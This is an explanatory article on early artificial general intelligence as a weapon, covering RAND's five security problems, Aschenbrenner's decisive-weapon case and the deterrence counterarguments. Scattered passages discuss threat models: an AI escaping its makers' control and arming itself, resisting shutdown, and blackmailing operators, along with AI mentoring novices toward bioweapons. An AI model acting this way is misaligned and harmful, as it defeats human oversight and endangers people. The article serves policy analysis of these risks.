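# Early artificial general intelligence as a weapon: military and criminal dangers and proposals to reduce them

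## What early AGI and weaponisation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, from writing and programming to planning and design. Armed forces have long been interested in AI that does one job well, such as recognising targets. But a system that could do most of what a staff officer, a weapons engineer or a skilled hacker does might shift the balance of power between states, or put dangerous weapons within reach of people who could not otherwise make them. This might happen while AGI is still new and poorly understood. Researchers disagree about how large the danger is and who poses the greatest threat, and some doubt that the danger depends on AGI.

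Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms. Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, is built for one kind of task, such as designing molecules. It can beat every human in its field and still be useless outside it. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can be applied to many tasks without being rebuilt for each. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term for models and systems that perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The term describes how many kinds of task a model can perform, not how well it performs them, so a general-purpose model need not be an AGI. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error and try again. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best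 humans in nearly every field.

AGI has no agreed definition. METR's *AGI* compares several, and METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a high bar that includes autonomy. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from systems on a par with unskilled people to systems that outdo every skilled person. The chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging AGI" on that scale. Others have defined AGI by the money it makes, for instance $100 billion in profits. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months.

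These differences of breadth, autonomy and threshold matter for weapons in different ways. A system that answers questions like an expert but cannot manage a long project might still greatly help a poisoner, though it could not run an arms factory.

### A definition from the study of war

One of the earliest definitions of AGI appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had brought the great powers to a stalemate, and that assemblers could break it. Arsenals would grow by doubling, so a state that started one doubling late would face a rival with twice its forces. Each side would then feel pressure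 to start first, and perhaps to strike first.

Gubrud saw AI as a second route to the same danger. Even if assemblers proved unworkable, he thought, computers that could replace human brains would eventually allow arms production and war to run without people. He defined advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They would also be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine or factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. A machine would qualify if it could take a person's place in such work, whether or not it was conscious.

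This matters militarily because Gubrud believed that people, not materials or technology, had limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and "resist being herded into senseless wars". A machine that could do their work would have none of these limits, and its owner could make as many copies as the factories allowed, without educating each one for twenty years. Copying is still central to discussion of AGI as a weapon. OpenAI's later definition also involved machines replacing people, but in the economy rather than in war.

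Gubrud added that he expected real systems to be only roughly like people, and to develop through "varied and unexpected forms" that would bypass human equivalence. If he was right, there may be no single day when AGI arrives.

### What "early" adds

Early AGI means the first systems at or near the human level: uneven in ability, and not yet far beyond human experts. The idea owes much to Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, who sort possible disasters by how powerful the AI is. Their scheme has three ages:

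- **Narrow AI** covers programs that play games or drive cars, and also the somewhat more capable "robotic brains" of autonomous drones and household robots.
- **Young AI** is above most humans but below superintelligence. It has begun to improve itself, probably with its makers' help at first, and may later turn against them and escape their control.
- **Mature AI** has taken over the Earth, and in the longest projections spreads beyond it.

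They added the idea of a middle age. Earlier writers had tended to assume that the first self-improving system would pull so far ahead of everyone that this in-between period hardly mattered, and that the system would then win by means too subtle for anyone to call war.

An early AGI could be strong enough to do enormous harm before it can foresee all the effects of its acts. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a young system might arm itself before it could predict events better than people can, even if a superintelligent one would use force carefully because it could work out the consequences. The young system would also be short of time, and might settle for a crude and violent plan because such a plan takes less computation to work out. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, on how war always turns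 out harder than expected.

This argument rests on first principles, not experiments, and it assumes more than the notion of early AGI requires. Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI improves itself and fights for its own survival, whereas an early AGI might do neither and simply follow a general's orders. It would still have the same gap between power and foresight, and so would the general using it. Their timeline is also outdated, since it relied on a 2017 survey of researchers that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061.

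### Where AI stands in late 2026

Few people in the industry would now put the date so far off. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models were producing new research mathematics as well as competition answers. Ability is still what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard problems and fail at easier ones. Their examples of failures included counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

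People disagree about whether this amounts to AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted reporters when the company released the model on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more guarded remarks, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Within days, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

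Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an early promoter of the term AGI, disagreed. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Legg kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His colleague Demis Hassabis, who requires AGI to have human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. Some experts think superintelligence could come as soon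 as 2027 because AI is speeding up research, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

The executives all have a stake in the question. Brockman and Huang have products to sell, and Legg and Hassabis work for a competitor of OpenAI. Most of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold, which may matter less for weapons than it seems. A model could fail Legg's test because it does badly at something an ordinary person finds easy, and still be better than nearly anyone at finding flaws in an enemy's software.

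### Forms of weaponisation and kinds of user

Weaponisation means using AI as a weapon, to make weapons, or to direct force. A computer virus that used some AI to adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it would itself be a weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss this case at length and think other writers have neglected it. AI could also help people make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An AI that plans a battle, such as the machine Gubrud describes, would direct force.

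The categories overlap. A widely watched 2017 video depicted fictional "slaughterbots", small drones that recognise people and kill them with explosives. Such drones combine a weapon with the software that aims it. AGI would make the categories even harder to separate. A state that relies on specialised AI needs one system to find software flaws, another to design materials and a third to plan operations. A single AGI could in principle do all of this, and its owner could move copies from one job to another overnight.

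The user might be a state, a criminal or terrorist, or the AI system itself. Turchin and Denkenberger also sort risks by who acts, which is sensible because it shows where to aim prevention. But they group hackers, national governments and doomsday cults together under "human terror", which is too coarse for questions of security. A rival can threaten a government's territory and armed forces in return, while a small group may have nothing comparable to threaten. The AI system as user is the most contested case, because it assumes a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Turchin and Denkenberger even argue that a self-improving system would tend to arm itself against rivals. There could also be disasters that no one intended, and they give the example of a wrong command to an army of robots.

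### Five security problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, drew up the most convenient map of the subject in February 2025. Mitre presented it to a US Senate subcommittee the following month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. What would the government do? He then named five problems:

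1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive advantage, for example a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in reply.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what military power depends on, such as the contest between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass. Here the advantage goes to the states that adopt the technology well, and they may not be the ones that invent it.
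3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes untrained people through the steps of developing a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but thinks the practical obstacles are falling.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, and might resist attempts to turn it off.
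5. **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, since governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to have, whether or not the belief is correct.

The main schools of thought focus on different dangers. Some people expect AGI to give one state a decisive "wonder weapon", and worry about the instability that would follow if rivals expected the same. Their critics expect nuclear deterrence and slow adoption to limit this danger, and think systemic shifts are a better guide to how AGI will affect military power. A third school is most concerned that AGI will empower nonexperts, particularly criminals and terrorists. A fourth fears artificial entities, and asks whether an AI system could arm itself.

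The view that specialised AI is dangerous enough contradicts the premise that these problems will arise only with AGI, and it matches none of the five. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification gives this view some support, since it lists both "AI in dangerous biotech" and a decisive strategic advantage among the risks of narrow AI.

Instability concerns nearly everyone, because fear of a weapon that does not exist can still drive a government to act. RAND returned to the race for AGI in September 2025 with *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government cannot simply work through the five problems one at a time. Mitre warned in a talk that progress on one could make another worse, according to NSI's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, publishing a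 powerful model would prevent any single state from monopolising it, but would also make it available to any would-be terrorist with a good enough computer.

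## The view that the first AGI could give one state a decisive weapon

A decisive weapon is a capability that lets its owner defeat a rival before the rival can respond. Nuclear powers are hard to defeat this way because each tries to keep a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. Some writers believe the first state with AGI could still do it by using the system to invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

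Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for this view in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States and its allies must build AGI first, because a dictator with AGI could conquer other countries and might never lose control of his own. Others share much of his fear but reject his remedy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a state bidding for dominance would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing altogether in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Mitre and Predd are the most tentative, listing a "wonder weapon" as one of five problems and saying only that AGI might produce one.

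### From one system to millions

An AGI would be software, so whoever had one could copy it. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*. A company that had just trained an AGI would therefore already own the machines to run many copies.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another essay in his series, Aschenbrenner estimated that AI could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night. He based this on a projection of the number of AI chips in use by 2027 and an assumption that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute. The owner could instead run about a million copies at 100 times human speed. He considers the exact figures less important than their enormous scale.

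In Aschenbrenner's scenario, such machines work first on AI research, rather than in the factories and armies Gubrud had imagined. Some copies could write software or design weapons straight away, but weapons research needs laboratories and test ranges, whereas an AI researcher reads papers, writes code and runs experiments on a computer. The copies would also have very few human AI researchers to outnumber. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that he thinks the number of top researchers behind the biggest advances may be only in "double digits".

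Aschenbrenner estimates that human researchers were making AI algorithms about three times as efficient every year, which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain over a decade. If the copies could do a decade's research in a year, they would achieve that whole gain in a year. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from a system already as good as an expert. The result would be superintelligence, perhaps within a year of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loop, with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each working at 100 times human speed, and think it could give the first mover a lasting advantage.

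Aschenbrenner agrees that the most serious obstacle is the need for experiments, since a million times as many researchers would have no more chips to run them on. He replies that his argument requires only a tenfold acceleration, not a millionfold one, and that tireless researchers who rarely made mistakes could get that much more out of the same hardware. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

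He also uses what he calls "napkin math" to account for ideas getting harder to find. Algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If the next 100-fold improvement again takes ten times the effort, it would make it possible to run 100 times as many automated researchers. That is more than enough to produce the following improvement, so the process would sustain itself.

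AI companies were also buying far more chips during those four years, which weakens this calculation. If the chips account for much of the progress, the figures overstate what extra researchers could do by themselves. Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised a related objection, which Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics who already work on machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies.

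Aschenbrenner allowed for a slower version, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, threefold a year later, and tenfold by 2028 or 2029. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of the loop were arguably visible in the work of coding agents at AI companies. They also cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of those who answered gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey records opinions about something nobody has observed, but it shows that the idea is not fringe.

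In Aschenbrenner's account, the first AGI matters militarily because it could build something much stronger than itself. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later and was a thousand times more powerful. Human-level systems would be "a more efficient version of what we already know". Zweibelson (2026) makes the same comparison for a military audience in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, and imagines a thousand clones of one system each producing a doctoral dissertation in a month. But Zweibelson defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability, which merges it with superintelligence and leaves out the step most open to doubt, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid basing their case on "AGI" because they consider it too vague a threshold.

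### How a small lead could grow

If AI speeds up research in general, a lead of a few years matters more. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to 20 or 30 years of progress at today's pace.

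Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with roughly equal numbers, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, all technologies that Iraq could understand. Aschenbrenner concludes that "no godlike advances are necessary".

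The comparison fairly illustrates what a technological gap can do in battle, but the coalition's weapons were already in service with trained crews, whereas a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner also cites Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards and, in Aschenbrenner's telling, an edge in technology and cunning. Cortés was also helped by thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

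Aschenbrenner goes further and suggests that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. The comparison with the Gulf War cannot support this, since six months at ten times the normal pace yields only five years of progress. Here he has different weapons in mind, namely hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, a limited swarm of drones, or a new disease. None of these requires rebuilding an army. Hacking also needs hardly any factories, so it is the candidate best suited to an early AGI.

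### A million programmers

Mitre's example of a model equal to a million top programmers is of this kind. It requires only a system about as good as today's best programmers and enough chips to run a million copies of it, not runaway growth in intelligence.

Suppose the model's owner, or a government that has taken control of it, sets these programmers to finding flaws in a rival's military and civilian networks. A large human team would work slowly, one system after another. A million copies could search thousands of systems at once, while other copies repaired the flaws in their own country's software. In time the owner might know a way into nearly everything the rival depended on, including the computers the rival would use to launch a cyberattack of its own, and could then attack all of these systems together. Mitre calls this "a splendid first cyber strike" that "completely disables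 a retaliatory cyberstrike". The phrase echoes the "splendid first strike" of nuclear theory, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them.

The strike Mitre describes disables only cyber retaliation, so a country that had lost its power grid might still have its missiles. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the attack would also have to reach nuclear command systems, or the attacker would have to be sure that the victim would not answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mitre does not assert either. He told the senators that such a capability could upset the military balance "in key theaters" and speed up the race for AGI.

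Threatening a rival with a weapon like this is also hard, because a government that described what it could do would prompt the rival to look for the flaws and fix them. That gives the government a strong reason to keep quiet. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might then enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, and the two sides could go to war each believing that it would win. The advantage would not last long either. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, notes that AI automates both the attack and the defence of software, and calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

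Mitre gives no estimate of how likely any of this is. In his spoken testimony, he urged the government to experiment with the technology, look for "pathways to a wonder weapon" and have plans ready in case China gets ahead.

### Weapons against a nuclear deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", which would give a state complete power to shape the world's future. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks concedes that a monopoly probably requires overcoming mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter who fires first, and calls that "a high bar". The cyber strike Mitre describes would bring subnuclear dominance at most. To gain a monopoly, the leading state would have to find its rival's nuclear forces or stop its missiles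 in flight.

**Finding submarines and mobile missiles.** Nuclear powers hide part of their arsenals on submarines and mobile launchers. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, with AI interpreting their signals, to locate even the quietest submarines now in service. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a "transparent ocean". In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines first deployed, detection would be 50 years beyond what anyone would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

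The tenfold figure is a supposition. Pruet and colleagues decline to make forecasts, and they say nobody knows when or how AI will speed up military science. The example also leaves out advances in concealment, although the same AI could presumably help design quieter submarines or better decoys. But it does illustrate well the mismatch between fast science and warships that take decades to plan, build and wear out.

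Finding most of the launchers would not be enough, since the few that remained could still destroy cities. A RAND report covered by Government Executive (2018) called the task "extremely technically challenging", but added that a tracking system could do harm even if it only seemed to work. A state that believed its missiles were exposed might build more of them or switch to weapons that are harder to find. Beliefs about AGI can have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which the participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the United States to respond more aggressively, and to cut short its normal procedures to do so.

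**Missile defence.** A state that could shoot down every incoming missile would not need to find the launchers. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As a sign of what is possible, he cites the claim that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of the missiles in an Iranian attack, which he puts at 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. His case depends more on the factories, which would have to be built first, than on the quality of today's interceptors.

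Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or even billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them or kill the people in charge. A state with a shorter lead over its rivals might use a smaller swarm to threaten to kill every enemy leader and official instantly. Generality would matter here because one system could design the drones, run their production and direct the attack. The drones would still have to be built in huge numbers and reach guarded sites at about the same time without anyone noticing.

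**New biological agents.** Aschenbrenner also fears diseases designed to harm particular ethnic groups, or a disease for which only the attacker has a cure. Either could kill on a vast scale. But these weapons look less useful than the others for winning a war against a nuclear power, because disease would not disable its missiles, and a government that identified the attacker could still retaliate. They would be useful for blackmail, or if the attacker could hide where the disease came from.

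Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science. He also suggests that a superintelligence might find a way to switch off every nuclear weapon from a distance, but he doesn't explain how.

### What the argument assumes

Any of these could deliver victory only if the capability arrived suddenly, a single state had it, that state quickly turned it into usable force, and its rival had no effective reply. The argument for sudden arrival is much better developed than the arguments for the other three conditions.

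Aschenbrenner argues at length for a sudden arrival, and Hendrycks and colleagues do so more briefly. Mitre assumes it without argument, which is acceptable in a planning exercise. Rendall and colleagues consider it a real possibility, but note that superintelligence might instead come slowly enough for other states to adapt.

Aschenbrenner wants one state to have exclusive possession of AGI but does not expect this by default. In 2024 he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI, and then race to superintelligence with less caution. Rendall and colleagues cite other writers who think that spying would make any lead short-lived. The first owner would also probably be a company, and Mitre described it as a difficulty for Washington that the government is not developing the technology itself. A state would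 have to take control of the system, or at least secure the company's cooperation, before it could have a monopoly.

Aschenbrenner's argument for fast conversion is thin. He thinks making robots work is mainly a software problem, which AGI would solve, so the need for physical labour would cause a delay of only a few years. He expects regulation and public resistance to slow down much of the economy, but thinks military competition might force governments to remove such obstacles to arms production. But he also believes that months could be decisive, so even a delay of a few years would matter. Danzig, whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. Mitre's warning about systemic shifts rests on the same point.

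Aschenbrenner largely assumes that the defender would have no effective reply. He writes that it would be "no contest" and describes what the attacker might build, but says little about what the defender might do. The political scientist James Fearon, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, and compare people who speculate about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If they are right, nobody, including Aschenbrenner, can be confident about whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

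A rival could also act before the weapon was ready. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. Aschenbrenner did expect "tremendous" incentives for first strikes early on, including attempts to disable an enemy's computing centres before that enemy's lead became permanent. He hoped a US lead of about two years would make the outcome so plain that China would accept a deal in which the United States promised not to interfere in its affairs and shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But such an obvious lead would also give China its clearest reason to attack while it still could.

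## The view that nuclear deterrence and slow adoption limit the danger

Nuclear powers have prepared for surprise attacks since the early Cold War, and several political scientists think these states could still strike back in a world with AGI. They also think armed forces would need years to turn a new system's ideas into working weapons, which would give rivals time to adapt.

James Fearon makes the fullest case for deterrence, in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from the point, made by the leading American nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, that in earlier wars a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon thinks this ability, more than the size of the explosions, made nuclear weapons revolutionary,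 and he doubts that AGI could remove it.

Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. In the past, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself with nuclear weapons, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has been unable to make it stop developing them. Fearon argues that if AGI made another country's economy many times larger, North Korea would still be too dangerous for that country to invade.

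Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but the auction may go to whoever cares more about the prize. AGI would make its owner stronger without making it care more. Fearon accepts that nuclear war is still possible, since the bidding could escalate out of control over somewhere like Taiwan.

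### Threats and replies

Like those who expect a decisive weapon, Fearon sees two ways out of this situation: a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. But he objects to debates in which AGI can do anything that physics allows, because no policy could help against such a machine. He illustrates the problem with a series of imagined threats and replies:

- An AGI breaks into a rival's nuclear command network. The rival can respond by physically isolating the network from all others, a precaution called an air gap.
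- The AGI gets around the air gap by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run the network. Fearon has no answer to this, but he suspects that if a machine could control a country's leaders, nuclear weapons would not be among its five biggest problems.
- The AGI perfects missile defence. Fearon doubts that this is feasible, and points out that nuclear bombs need not arrive by missile. Traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs across borders, so a government might smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in advance.
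- The AGI detects every attempt at smuggling. "That would really be something," Fearon replies.

Russia has already taken some steps of this kind. Worries about American missile defence seem to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that, to cope with the "transparent ocean" Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal, where no enemy could hunt them.

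Some of these remedies are themselves alarming. A warhead hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident, or someone else could find it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that if nuclear powers thought their weapons were becoming easier to destroy, they would move closer to hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous warnings seriously. Fearon claims only that the effort to restore deterrence would work, and accepts that it could be costly and dangerous.

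Fearon also argues that some limits apply to any intelligence, however great. An AGI could not break the laws of physics. It could not know which plan of attack a general had chosen by tossing a coin in private, at least until the orders went out. It also could not forecast a single event that depends on countless small causes, such as whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day next year. A disarming strike would be hard to predict for the same reason. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but nobody can rehearse the destruction of a rival's entire arsenal. He doesn't see how an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of untested steps all have to go right.

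### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real arsenal. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is:

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

The attacker has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, and on average two survive. To raise the chance to 99 per cent, it would have to miss no more than about one launcher in 20,000.

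The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose all the launchers receive their orders through one network, and a flaw in it gives the attacker an even chance of disabling them all at once. If that fails, the attacker can still try to destroy them one by one. The chance of complete success is then about 57 per cent. An AGI that was good at finding software flaws would look for this kind of shared weakness. But correlated failures can also hurt the attacker. If its own software fails during the attack, or its satellites all mistake the same decoy for a launcher, dozens of launchers might survive instead of two.

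Fearon argues that governments can reduce the danger of a shared flaw by isolating their command networks more strictly. He adds that an attacker who did disable a network would gain only a temporary advantage, and would have to follow up with a physical attack or the overthrow of the government. But isolation does not protect a network completely. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection, though the operation was very difficult.

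Past cyberattacks have mostly fallen short of expectations. According to the Cato Institute, the United States tried to disrupt the command and guidance systems used in North Korean missile tests but failed to halt the country's weapons programme. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, thinks a shortage of human experts has limited such operations more than anything else, and expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, the results of past attacks are a poor guide to what an AGI could do.

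### Hiding from a better searcher

An attacker must find an enemy's nuclear launchers before it can destroy them. Edward Geist of RAND argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that better sensors and computers will not reliably enable an attacker to find them. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a favourable review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

The data may be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs some theory about which reports to ignore, and cannot get it from the reports themselves, since they might be false too.

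The other reason comes from computer science. Many different arrangements of launchers, decoys and ordinary lorries could produce the same signals. Extra sensors would rule out some of them, but each new piece of data has to be checked against all the rest, and Geist thinks this work would grow faster than the computing power available. Such problems are "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

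Geist has not shown for certain that AGI will not solve this problem well enough for a disarming strike, although Fearon reads Geist that way. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and Lin points out that the result concerns the worst cases, whereas a commander might face an easier one. Approximate answers can also take much less computing. However, they would be less useful to an attacker who had to find every launcher, and the defender would try to make the case as hard as possible.

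Geist thinks AI would help the defender more than the attacker, because the defender knows where its own forces are and can test its deceptions on them. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the movements of real vehicles until an enemy's sensors produced a meaningless picture. British planners in the Second World War worked informally and still convinced Germany that the invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. An AI could plan such deceptions systematically. Geist and Blumenthal expect the result to be a "more jittery world", in which no country can tell how strong its rivals are.

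### Could an AI lead make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a detailed counterargument. He argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Engineering, testing and paperwork account for much of the price of satellites and missiles. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If AI did most of this intellectual work, Pimpale thinks, the leading country's costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

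The leader could then afford radar satellites to search for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make governments more willing to order one. The rival could build more launchers, but each might cost more to build than the leader would spend neutralising it.

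This is a serious reply to Fearon because it does not require AGI to have magical powers, but Pimpale's figures do not quite support it. He starts with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, then shows how the balance would change if the interceptor cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall in price. He forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor and the missile cost the same, and the defender could still add cheap decoys.

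Tracking submarines would remain difficult too. Shashank Joshi of the *Economist* notes in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that radio waves barely penetrate water, so underwater drones have trouble communicating. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks in the same interview that very advanced AI might help solve that problem. Even so, a country would need years to launch these satellites and interceptors, and its rivals would see the launches. Pimpale's scenario therefore depends on a large lead lasting years, which the first AGI might not provide.

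According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), the two researchers conclude more cautiously that AI "probably" won't end deterrence.

### From invention to use

The slow-adoption argument applies to ordinary warfare as well as nuclear weapons. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people who expect AGI to transform war often confuse a technical breakthrough with a government's use of it. He compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed military power through many separate applications and by making countries richer, so he thinks it is a mistake to look for an AI equivalent of the nuclear bomb. He also worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and outdated budgeting hold back the US government, and that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

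In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in general. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In Jotwell's example from law, creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly.

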